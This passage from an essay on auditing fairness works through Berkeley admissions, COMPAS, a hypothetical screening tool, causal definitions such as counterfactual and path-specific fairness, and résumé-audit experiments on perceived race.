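| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
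| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* gives more exact totals of 44.5% and 30.4%. According to the documentation for *UCB_applicants*, a version of the same data with one row per applicant, these figures do not appear in the 1975 article and their origin is unclear.

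A companion page from the University of Pennsylvania applies each sex's admission rates to the combined mix of applicants and gets 39% for men and 43% for women. But the choice of mix matters more here than it does for the screening tool. With the women's mix of departments, the men's rates give about 30%, the same as the women's actual rate. With the men's mix, the women's rates give about 51.5%, 7 points above the men's actual rate. The within-department gap in women's favour is therefore 0, 4 or 7 points, depending on the mix. Most of the variation comes from department A, where women had a 20-point lead but made up few of the applicants.

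The within-level gap of zero is also an average of gaps that cancel. When departments are weighted by women's applications, women's leads in four departments offset men's leads of 3 and 4 points in C and E, which together received more than half of those applications. An auditor who reports a single within-level figure should therefore show the rates for each level beside it.

The statistician William Kruskal objected that equal rates within departments could mislead if some unrecorded factor, such as applicants' state of residence, affected both their choice of department and their chance of admission. Bhadane and colleagues suggest technical skill as another. Suppose a department receives 100 applications from men, 40 of them strong, and 100 from women, 80 of them strong. It admits 75% of the strong men, 50% of the strong women and 25% of everyone else. This gives 45 men and 45 women, so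 the overall rates are equal even though strong men are admitted at a rate 25 percentage points higher than strong women. Adding a field for applicants' strength would reveal this gap, whereas the field added for the screening tool made a gap disappear.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the six-department data while allowing for unrecorded factors of this kind and concluded that whether the decisions were fair cannot be determined from those data. Kruskal's objection challenges only the inference that the committees did not discriminate, not the accuracy of the department rates.

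### Controls that carry the unfairness

Even with complete records, an auditor would have to decide whether to compare people within departments. If some departments discouraged women from applying, a within-department comparison leaves out the harm to the women who did not apply.

*Pediatric appendicitis rupture rate* describes this problem in research on children's access to care. Most earlier studies had found little evidence of racial or ethnic disparities in how often the appendix ruptured. The paper attributes this to "overcontrolling", or holding constant the factors through which the disparity arises. It therefore reports four models. The first includes only race and ethnicity, the second adds sex and age, the third adds neighbourhood income, insurance and source of admission, and the fourth adds features of the hospital. The paper recommends that policy target the disparities in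 the second model, because no policy can change a child's sex or age.

Adjustment can also reveal a problem. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* gives an example from the treatment of high blood pressure. Black participants are often younger than white participants, and younger adults are more likely to get their blood pressure under control. Comparing people of similar age can therefore reveal barriers facing Black participants that a raw comparison may mask.

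*Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* states that choosing controls "reflects a value judgment". Researchers adjust for the sources of difference they consider allowable and leave the others in the disparity. Some fields have a published rule for this choice. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* adopts the US Institute of Medicine's definition, which excludes differences in care due to patients' health status. The veterans study follows a similar framework. Its first model adjusts for age, sex, health and type of care, its second adds rurality and the local supply of physicians, and its third adds education, income and insurance. Readers can see how much of each gap remains after each set of controls.

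*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposes replacing the list of controls with a single control, each person's estimated risk or qualification. An auditor of a bank would compare approval rates for Black and white applicants with the same estimated risk of default. The auditor would no longer control separately for irrelevant requirements, which can shrink the measured gap. The approach is attractive where good outcome data exist, because it ties the comparison to the legitimate purpose of the decision. Unrecorded factors can still distort the estimates, and the paper offers a way to test how sensitive the estimates are to them. The employer in the screening tool example has no outcome data, so it could not use the method yet.

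For the screening tool, an auditor could report the raw gap, then the gap among applicants with the same experience, then the gap among those who also match on work record. Each control needs a stated reason, such as evidence that experience improves performance in the job. Without that evidence, the second and third figures show only which records are associated with the gap.

### What the records have to be like

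Ajarra and Basu (2026) emphasise in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that a disparity depends on the population as well as the tool. Suppose the employer stops advertising in the places where B's inexperienced job-seekers look, and 400 of the 700 no longer apply. The unchanged tool then selects 180 + 45 = 225 of B's 600 applicants, or 37.5%. The gap falls from 21.5 to 12.5 points, although 60 fewer members of B get interviews. Both gaps are correct for the people who applied, but someone tracking the gap would see an improvement that B's job-seekers did not experience. Earlier decisions can distort other records in the same way. For example, police determine who appears in their data when they choose whom to stop.

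Group labels have to be reliable too. If clerical errors swapped the labels of 100 randomly chosen applicants from each group, the recorded gap would be 17.2 points instead of 21.5. Missing labels can widen the gap. If half of B's experienced applicants left the question blank, the records would contain 195 selections among 850 members of B, or 22.9%, and the gap would be about 27 points.

In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) studied audits that recommend a method for reducing disparities. Tomar set up audits to choose among five methods, using data from a large US census survey, then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from those methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different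 rows of data, so the two percentages do not separate the effect of missing labels from that of chance. Tomar concludes only that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the whole audit did.

With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, above the rate for reruns. But some methods had become identical, and the audit broke ties between them alphabetically. Counting identical methods as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

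The two calculations for the screening tool show that gaps computed from incomplete labels can be wrong. Tomar simulated the missing labels but measured disparities with the true ones, so the study did not test for this error, and its results do not show that incomplete labels are harmless.

Tomar proposes nine items that every such audit should disclose. Three describe what the audit compared: the candidate methods, the rule for choosing among them, and any methods that gave identical predictions. Three more help a reader judge the size of a reported change: how often a plain rerun changes the result, how many labels were available, and whether some groups lost more labels than others. The last three are the gaps for combinations of race and sex, the accuracy for the worst-served combination, and which combination that is. For a simple audit of selection rates, the number and pattern of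 missing labels matter most.

The recorded outcome must also measure what the auditor says it measures. The COMPAS audits use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, but Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor offences such as drug use. A "false positive" in those data is a person with a high score whom the police did not arrest again, whether or not that person reoffended. Practitioners sometimes use arrests for violent crime instead because they believe these are less prone to the problem.

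An audit may correctly record an outcome that is only distantly related to what matters to people. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with real outcomes. The screening tool's rates, for example, measure interviews, and the gap in job offers could be larger or smaller. That is a good reason to count job offers as well, which would also be descriptive.

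### Responsibility, remedies and values

Proponents of causal definitions object that group metrics cannot distinguish people who fare worse because of their group from people whose group merely correlates with a worse outcome. This is true, and the distinction matters if an applicant from group B alleges that a recruiter marked her down for belonging to B, because selection rates can support her allegation but cannot establish it.

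Other kinds of responsibility do not depend on that distinction. The employer chose the tool and can be asked to justify its use of work records. Evidence that people with unbroken records do the job better would be a good justification. Neither the request nor the evidence requires group membership to have a causal effect. The descriptive audit makes the request more specific by showing that work records are associated with 6.5 points of the gap.

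The descriptive reading is a weaker guide to remedies, because choosing a remedy requires predicting what a change would do. Fleisher warns against changing a metric without changing whatever made the system unfair. A court could equalise false positive rates by giving every white defendant a higher risk score, which would do nothing for Black defendants. Similarly, one method in Tomar's study set separate cut-offs for each group to equalise error rates. It narrowed the gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination.

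A description can still indicate where to look for a remedy. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* cites work by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which adjusting for the hospital substantially reduced the disparity between Black and white patients after emergency surgery. Hospitals are therefore an obvious place to investigate. Whether better hospitals would narrow the gap is a causal question, but it is about changing hospitals rather than patients' race.

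Some remedies work as long as a statistical pattern persists, whatever its cause. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so the score overstated women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women to avoid this problem. This correction does not depend on whether sex causes the difference in reoffending.

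Critics are also right that choosing comparisons is a value judgement. *Relative notions of fairness* treats both the choice of groups and the reasons for caring about their differences as normative questions. The size of the gap also depends on the reference point. B's selection rate is 21.5 points below A's but only 10.75 points below the 39.25% rate for all applicants. The birth-outcomes study uses the second kind of comparison.

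An auditor's values determine only which figure to compute. Two auditors who disagree about whether work records are a fair basis for hiring can still agree that the within-level gap is 6.5 points without controlling for work records and zero with that control. Causal analysis also requires a value judgement, since the analyst has to decide which causal paths are fair. The practical danger is that an auditor makes the choice without disclosing it, or after seeing which comparison makes the client look better. Publishing the raw gap beside every adjusted one removes most of that danger.

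### Wording an audit report

A small change in wording can turn an accurate finding into a claim the data do not support. The pairs below use figures from the screening tool, COMPAS and Berkeley.

| Accurate | Overclaiming | What the data do not establish |
|---|---|---|
| The tool selected 50% of A's 1,000 applicants and 28.5% of B's 1,000, a gap of 21.5 points (95% interval 17 to 26). | Belonging to B lowers an applicant's chance of an interview by 21.5 points. | An effect of group |
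| Using B's mix of experience, 15 points of the gap go with different experience and 6.5 points lie within experience levels. | Lack of experience causes 15 points of the gap and discrimination causes 6.5. | The cause of either part |
| Applicants with the same experience and work record had the same selection rate in both groups. | The tool does not discriminate against B. | That using work records is fair, or that no other field would reveal a gap |
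| The gap fell from 21.5 to 12.5 points, while applications from B fell from 1,000 to 600. | The tool has become fairer. | Any change in the tool |
| Of the defendants whom police did not arrest again within two years, 42.3% of Black and 22.0% of White defendants had a high-risk label. | COMPAS wrongly labels 42.3% of Black defendants who do not reoffend. | Who reoffended |
| Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments. | The admissions committees treated men and women equally. | That the men and women applying to each department were equally qualified |

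Phrases such as "due to", "because of" and "penalty" need particular care because readers will take them causally. So does "explained by" when an economist uses it for a purely arithmetical share. An auditor can overclaim in the institution's favour as well as against it, and "the tool does not discriminate" needs at least as much evidence as "the tool discriminates". Descriptive wording can still be blunt, as in "Applicants from B got interviews little more than half as often as applicants from A", which the employer's records fully support.

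## Treating race or sex as a variable in a causal model

An auditor who calls the screening tool's 6.5-point gap within experience levels an effect of group membership needs a causal model in which group is a variable. Holland would object that nobody can intervene on that variable. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed structural causal models, replies that an intervention is an operation on a model, so nobody has to be able to carry it out in practice.

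### Interventions that nobody can perform

Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x. The result is well defined for any variable in a model, including race. However, in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), Pearl accepts that we may learn nothing about the world from a well-defined property of a model, such as whether its number of variables is prime. He therefore explains what researchers can learn from the effect of an impossible intervention.

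Suppose a diet affects lifespan only by changing cholesterol. In a linear model, the diet's effect on lifespan is ab, where a is the effect of the diet on cholesterol and b is the effect of cholesterol on lifespan. b is the effect of setting cholesterol directly, which nobody can do. But if b is zero, a researcher can rule out every diet that would work by lowering cholesterol, including untried ones. An impossible intervention can also be a step in a calculation. One method of estimating the effect of smoking on cancer uses the effect of setting the amount of tar in the lungs, a term that drops out of the final formula. Pearl compares this to using complex numbers in algebra.

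In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl answers the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who argued that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because losing weight by diet and by exercise may have different results. Pearl's do(obesity) is a minimal change in which nature sets a person's obesity and leaves everything else intact. Drivers similarly talk about the effect of tyre pressure on the ride, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it.

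The economist Guido Imbens (2019) objects in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* that it is unclear what do(obesity) means when nobody has specified the mechanism. He also doubts that policymakers should care about an effect that no imaginable intervention would produce. On the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl replies that the founders of econometrics would have written earthquake damage as a function of the earthquake's intensity without hesitation.

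Etievant and Viallon (2019) show in *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* that the effect of do(X) equals the effect of a practical intervention if that intervention affects the outcome only through X. If the intervention also affects the outcome in other ways, as exercise probably does, do(X) captures only part of its effect.

Pearl lists race alongside obesity and cholesterol, but the comparison is imperfect because diets work by changing cholesterol, while policies against discrimination change how employers and schools respond to race, not race itself. The effect of race therefore does not limit what these policies can achieve in the way that b limits a diet. Pearl's other use, as a step in a calculation, fits race better. If an analyst sets group to A in the screening tool's equation for selection and leaves B's experience unchanged, B's selection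 rate becomes 35%. An employer could feasibly produce the same rate by applying A's rates to B's applicants.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this kind of intervention into a fairness criterion. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write X for the person's other recorded traits and D(g) for the decision when an intervention sets the group to g. The criterion requires, for every decision d and every alternative group g′,

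P(D(g) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D(g′) = d | X = x, G = g)

Both sides concern the same people, those who actually have traits x and belong to group g. On the right-hand side, any traits that group membership affects can change.

Pearl's procedure for calculating a counterfactual has three steps. We can apply it to the experienced applicant from B whom the screening tool rejected, using the three-line model, in which U determines experience and V determines selection.

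1. Infer her background variables. An experienced member of B must have U below 0.3. The tool selects 60% of such applicants and rejected her, so V is between 0.6 and 1.
2. Change the attribute by replacing the line for G with G ← A.
3. Recompute. Members of A have experience if U is below 0.6, so she still has it. The selection rate is now 70%, so the tool selects her if V is below 0.7. The chance of this is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 25%.

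The first step of the fairness criterion itself uses only her group and traits, not the decision she received, because Kusner and colleagues wanted a criterion for designing predictors not yet built. For B's experienced applicants, the criterion compares their actual rate of 60% with the 70% they would have had as members of A. B's inexperienced applicants have U above 0.3, and 3/7 of them would have had experience as members of A. Their rate would then have been 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 20 = 41.4% instead of 15%. The tool therefore fails the criterion at both levels of experience. Averaged over all of B's applicants, the shortfalls of 10 and 26.4 points equal the full 21.5 points.

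To build a counterfactually fair predictor, an analyst can use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, including inferred background variables. This may require the attribute as an input. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, leaving the part that reflects aggressiveness.

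The paper also tests the method on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. One fair predictor uses an inferred variable called "knowledge", and another uses the part of each score that race and sex do not predict. Their typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, slightly higher than the 0.873 for a predictor that used everything, including race and sex. The paper checks fairness with data simulated from its own causal model, so the experiment cannot show that the model is right.

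The counterfactual result for B's experienced applicants depends on the choice of model. The three-line model uses one number, U, for both of a person's possible histories, so anyone who gained experience in B would also have gained it in A. An alternative model uses separate, independent numbers to determine experience in the two groups. It fits the table equally well, and would also fit any experiment that assigned people to groups. But under this model only 60% of B's experienced applicants would have had experience as members of A, so their selection rate there would have been 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50%, lower than the 60% they got in B. Their counterfactual disadvantage under the first model is therefore an advantage under the second, although the average effect over all of B's applicants is still 21.5 points.

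Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even experimental data, and they recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as provisional conjectures. They still prefer the individual criterion to a comparison of averages, because a process that helps half of a group and harms the other half can have an average effect of zero.

### Who decides which paths are unfair

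Counterfactual fairness forbids any effect of the protected attribute on the decision, direct or indirect. For Berkeley admissions, Bhadane and colleagues prove that if no unrecorded factor confounds the comparison, a counterfactually fair process must admit men and women at the same overall rate. Berkeley's process would fail this standard even if each department ignored sex, because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

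Path-specific fairness relaxes the requirement. An analyst lists the causal paths from the attribute to the decision that count as unfair, and the attribute may affect the decision along any other path. In the version in Kusner and colleagues' appendix, traits that lie on no unfair path keep their actual values when the attribute changes:

P(D(g, f) = d | X = x, G = g) = P(D(g′, f) = d | X = x, G = g)

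Here f stands for the person's actual values of those traits. In the Berkeley admissions case, Kusner and colleagues would hold the choice of department fixed because they consider it the applicant's free choice, whatever cultural conditions influence it. Someone who thinks some departments discourage women from applying would list the path through department choice as unfair, and the definition allows this too.

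For the screening tool, the size of the unfair effect depends heavily on which causal paths are listed as unfair. Suppose group affects both experience and work record, and the tool responds to these two fields but not to group itself. If only direct use of group is unfair, the unfair effect is zero. It rises to 6.5 points if the path through work records is also counted as unfair, and to 21.5 points if the path through experience is added as well.

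Silva (2024), who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that deciding which attributes to protect is a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. The same reasoning applies to deciding which causal paths are fair. Plečko and Bareinboim want lawyers, social scientists and policymakers to help make such judgements and to allow for genuine business requirements. An employer and its rejected applicants may still disagree about which paths are fair. An auditor who reports the effect under only one list of fair paths settles that disagreement in favour of whoever wrote the list, so auditors should report the effect under each list that an affected party might defend.

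### Splitting the gap into three parts

An analyst needs a graph to split an observed gap, but not necessarily a detailed one. The standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim sorts the variables into four sets: the protected attribute G, the outcome D, confounders Z, which G does not affect, and mediators W, which G may affect. Arrows run from G and Z to W, and from all three to D. G and Z may share hidden causes, but the basic model allows no other hidden common causes between the sets. The analyst does not have to draw any arrows within Z or within W.

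The model splits the gap between A and B into three parts. D(A, W(B)) is the decision people would get if the tool treated them as members of A but their mediators had the values they would have had in B.

Direct: P(D(A, W(B)) = 1) − P(D(B) = 1)

Indirect: P(D(A) = 1) − P(D(A, W(B)) = 1)

Spurious: [P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D(A) = 1)] − [P(D = 1 | G = B) − P(D(B) = 1)]

The direct, indirect and spurious parts add up to the observed gap. Plečko and Bareinboim give the indirect part the opposite sign and subtract it. The spurious part is the observed gap minus the gap that would result from setting people's group by intervention. It is zero if group and selection have no common causes.

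If experience is the only mediator and there is no confounder, D(A, W(B)) applies A's selection rates to B's mix of experience, which gives 35%. The direct effect is 35 − 28.5 = 6.5 points and the indirect effect is 50 − 35 = 15 points. These figures are the same as in the descriptive decomposition, but they now have a causal interpretation, which holds only if the graph is correct. The table below compares this graph with two others that fit the same selection rates.

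| Graph | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience is the only mediator | 6.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Experience and work record are both mediators | 0 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Experience is a mediator and region of upbringing is a confounder | 0 | 14.25 | 7.25 |

The second graph includes the work-record field. Among applicants who matched on this field, selection rates did not differ by group. If group affects work records, the effect previously treated as direct is indirect. For the third graph, suppose A and B are religious groups and the extra field records whether an applicant grew up in a city, with the same numbers as for unbroken work records. An intervention on religion would not change where applicants grew up, so part of the gap is not an effect of religion.

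A decision-maker may take race or sex into account even when the average direct effect is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than a young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect is zero. They therefore recommend measuring effects within narrower groups, such as young applicants, where opposing effects are less likely to cancel out.

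### Bounding the effects in COMPAS scores

Even with a correct graph, the available data may not determine the three parts. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) compute ranges instead. Their algorithm samples thousands of models that fit both the graph and the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects.

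They then applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS data, counting a score above 5 as high. African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to have a high score. The direct and indirect effects of race were both zero, and the range for the spurious part was 23.5 to 27.7 points.

The two zeros follow from the graph. A search algorithm found a family of graphs compatible with the data, and the researchers used background assumptions to reduce it to one, which has no directed path from race to the score. In such a graph, intervening on race does not change the score, so the spurious part equals the observed gap. The range is an indirect estimate of that gap, which anyone can calculate by subtracting one rate from another.

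The paper's explanation of the result is therefore misleading. It describes the range as the increase in a defendant's chance of a high score if the defendant had been African-American, "solely through the spurious paths". In the paper's own graph, that change would have no effect on the score. The formula for the spurious part compares two different groups of defendants without changing anyone's race.

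Other graphs are at least as plausible. The paper's introductory diagram has an arrow from race to prior criminal records, because a biased judge may punish the same act more harshly. Plečko and Bareinboim also treat prior offences as a mediator in their COMPAS example. If that arrow is included, some of the 25.4 points could be an indirect effect of race. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that a different search algorithm could produce a different graph. They also argue that a spurious gap can still be unfair, because an algorithm may infer where defendants live and use that information against African-Americans. That complaint is reasonable, but it does not depend on what would happen if someone's race were different.

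The ranges for other attributes were wide. For defendants over 30, being under 30 instead would directly raise the chance of a high score by somewhere between 3 and 45 points. For sex, the spurious part could be anywhere from −12.8 to 15.2 points, so its direction is unknown.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness requires far more assumptions than demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the extra assumptions add little, because satisfying either criterion leads to satisfying the other.

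One half of their argument starts from a counterfactually fair predictor. If it depends only on background variables that are independent of group, its predictions have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. Silva accepts this for simple models but not in general, because a predictor may also use confounders, which differ between groups but don't change under an intervention on group. In the COMPAS graph, for example, the scores satisfy counterfactual fairness for race despite a gap of 25.4 points.

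The other half starts from any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter treat its output as an estimate of a background variable and define a new predictor that returns that estimate. The output is independent of group, so it meets their condition for a background variable, and intervening on group does not change it. The new predictor is therefore counterfactually fair.

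Silva objects that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything, and gives a counterexample. Suppose everyone has two potential test scores, one for each group, and both follow bell curves. A predictor gives people their standard score within their own group, so about 2% of each group score above 2. This satisfies demographic parity. But whether a person with a standard score of 2 would have got the same score in the other group depends on the correlation between the two potential scores. If the correlation is 1, the score would be the same. If it is 0.5, the person's score in the other group would be centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.87. No experiment can reveal the correlation, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

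Silva is right that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness in a given causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier theorem showing this and say that their own result lets them build a causal model "of our choice". Their result still matters for audits because a company that may choose its own causal model can present any predictor with equal selection rates as counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness adds something to demographic parity only when there are independent reasons to believe the model.

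### The policies that pass causal tests

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) study what happens when decisions must satisfy causal definitions of fairness. In their main example, colleges value both academic preparation and diversity but differ in how much weight they give to diversity. They prove that policies satisfying the causal definitions they study are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some feasible alternative is better by the standards of every such college. Under their conditions, one prominent definition allows only policies that admit every applicant with the same probability.

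The screening tool makes it easy to see how this can happen. Suppose a rule may use only group and experience, and write s for the selection rate it gives to each combination. In the three-line model, every experienced member of B would also have experience in A, but only half of A's experienced members would have it in B. Counterfactual fairness then requires

s(B, yes) = s(A, yes)

s(A, yes) = ½ s(B, yes) + ½ s(B, no)

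s(A, no) = s(B, no)

The first two lines imply that s(B, no) equals s(A, yes), and the third makes all four rates equal, so the only fair rule is a lottery.

If the employer keeps its current total of 785 interviews, the lottery selects 39.25% of all applicants, or about 392 from each group. About 353 of those selected would have experience. The employer could instead interview 393 experienced applicants from A, all 300 experienced applicants from B, and 92 of B's others. The split between groups would be almost the same, but 693 interviewees would have experience. Anyone who values both experience and an even split would prefer this to the lottery.

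Silva replies that counterfactual fairness restricts the information a predictor may use and was never meant to settle how an institution allocates places. Defenders can also reply that the predictor could use an estimate of U, which measures how readily a person gains experience, instead of experience itself. The average U is 0.15 for B's experienced applicants and 0.30 for A's, where lower is better, so an employer ranking by U would put B's first because they had a lower chance of gaining experience. But the employer never observes U. It can use only these averages, which depend on group and experience, and a rule based on them does not satisfy the equations above.

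The other reply concerns the standard of comparison, since the colleges in the theorem care about preparation and diversity, not about whether race affected an individual decision. Someone who thinks such an effect wrongs the applicant could accept a less prepared class to avoid it. The theorem does not refute that position, but it shows that the class can be much less prepared.

### What the graph adds to the data

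Most of the information in a graph is in its missing arrows. An arrow from group to selection allows for an effect that may be zero, while leaving the arrow out assumes there is no effect. Some missing arrows have implications that an analyst can check, such as that two variables are unrelated among people who match on a third. Pearl argues that such tests give empirical content to claims about causes that cannot be manipulated, much as astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from the path of Uranus. But the simplest graph of the screening tool has an arrow between every pair of its three variables, group, experience and selection, so its only real assumption is that they have no hidden common causes. An analyst cannot test that assumption with data on those three variables alone.

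The rest has to come from knowledge of how the world works, and experts may disagree about it. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, which the protected attribute does not affect. But Kusner and colleagues, in an example about policing, draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because of historically segregated housing. The choice determines whether a gap associated with neighbourhood counts as spurious or as an indirect effect of race. Drawing the graph at least makes the disagreement visible, which controlling for zip code in a regression does not.

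The graph also depends on what the variable "group" stands for. Kusner and colleagues describe an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be feasible alone, though they cannot all be carried out together. This is a reasonable reading of the notation, but the analyst still has to say which interventions it includes. If group means membership from birth, experience can be a mediator, and the direct effect in the screening tool is 6.5 points. If it means membership at the moment of application, experience is a confounder. The direct effect is then the average gap over all 2,000 applicants, weighting the 10-point gap by the 45% with experience and the 5-point gap by the 55% without. This gives 7.25 points, and the other 14.25 points of the total gap are spurious.

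Each calculation gives do(G = A) a definite meaning within its own model. When a rejected applicant asks what would have happened had she belonged to A, neither the notation nor the employer's records can establish which model describes the change she has in mind.

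## Changing what the decision-maker perceives instead of the person

A researcher can ask what the recruiter would have done if a rejected application from a member of B had appeared to come from a member of A, rather than what would have happened if the applicant herself had belonged to A. The recruiter is then the unit that receives the treatment, and the treatment is what the recruiter sees. Holland's objection does not apply, because the same recruiter could have opened either application. Researchers can run this experiment by writing the applications themselves and choosing the names at random.

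### Two résumé experiments

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave each résumé a distinctively white or African-American name, so the two sets did not differ systematically in anything else. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks for interviews. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, about one in 10 résumés with white names got a callback, compared with about one in 15 with African-American names. The relative gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes. A better résumé also raised callbacks more for white names than for African-American ones.

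Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the same design on a scale large enough to compare companies. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers, for 11,000 entry-level openings according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. Employers contacted the presumed white applicants 9.5% more often, according to Allwork.Space, which cites the New York Times. This gap is far smaller than the earlier experiment's 50%, but the two experiments covered different employers and jobs many years apart, so the comparison does not show that discrimination has declined.

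Racial gaps varied widely between companies. Their standard deviation was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one company in 23. The average gap between men and women was not significant, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, explains that some firms favoured women and others favoured men.

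Researchers agree on how such experiments work but not on what they change. The experiments could change the recruiter's perception of race, one element of race itself, or a signal from which people infer race.

### Perceived race

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. An effect of perceived race is the difference between the decision a decision-maker would make if they perceived a person as Black and the decision they would make if they perceived the same person as white.

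The proposal also specifies when the treatment occurs, which in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal* (Greiner, 2010) is when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race or sex. A researcher can therefore hold constant whatever came before that moment, but not anything the perception may have affected.

Greiner uses education as an example. A woman who applies for a job has already finished her schooling, so a researcher should compare her with men who have the same number of years. But the employer decides how much to value those years after learning her sex. If the employer values a year of schooling less in a woman, comparing men and women whose schooling the employer values equally would hide the discrimination.

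The distinction matters in court. In a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert used 20,059 stop forms to estimate the effect of being Latino on warnings, citations and arrests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, recounts that the judge faulted the analysis for leaving out factors such as how drivers behaved towards the police. But an officer notices and records a driver's behaviour after seeing the driver. On Greiner and Rubin's approach, the record may therefore be an effect of perceived ethnicity, and controlling for it could hide part of the effect the expert was trying to estimate.

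In *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post, Greiner says the approach works well only if we are willing not to hold the decision-maker responsible for whatever happened before the moment of perception. We usually don't hold employers responsible for the schools their applicants attended, for example. Greiner contrasts this with a university that gives women's sports teams less money because its female students are less interested in sport. Stereotypes probably shaped those students' preferences, and we may want the university to counteract those stereotypes. If we do, a researcher cannot treat the students' interest as a background variable.

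The approach also needs a specific decision-maker, which can be an institution such as a jury or a firm. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, rules out "the public" and the set of all US employers, because they have no single moment of first perception and it is hard to imagine changing all their perceptions at once. The approach would therefore not cover the effect of gender on salaries nationwide. It still allows the average effect in the large résumé experiment, because a researcher can define an effect for each job opening separately and then take the mean.

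Two further assumptions are less secure. The first is that the way a decision-maker comes to perceive someone's race does not affect the decision, so a name, a photograph and an hour's conversation would all have the same effect. The second is that the decision on one application does not depend on the names on the others. This is doubtful when several fictitious applications go to the same opening, because a recruiter who has already contacted one applicant may be less interested in the next.

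Suppose a recruiter, not software, had made the selections in the screening tool's table. The gaps of 10 points among experienced applicants and 5 points among the rest would estimate the effect of perceived group only if applications with the same experience looked alike in every other way the recruiter cared about. They might differ, for example, in the field for unbroken work records. A researcher can prevent such differences by writing the applications.

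### Race as a bundle of sticks

In a 2016 article, Wasow and Sen compare race to a bundle of sticks, a composite of many elements that include names, dialects and neighbourhoods. Some of these elements are much easier to change than others. A researcher may be able to vary one of them, even though nobody can assign the whole bundle.

One of the two designs they describe exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue, as the résumé experiments do, but it doesn't require an experiment. Sen (2012), in *Essays on Causality, Race, and the Law*, found that the American Bar Association rated minority and female nominees to the federal courts as less qualified than white and male nominees with similar education, ideology and experience. Here the association is the unit and the nominee's race or sex is the cue, although nobody assigned the cues at random and the nominees may have differed in unrecorded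 ways.

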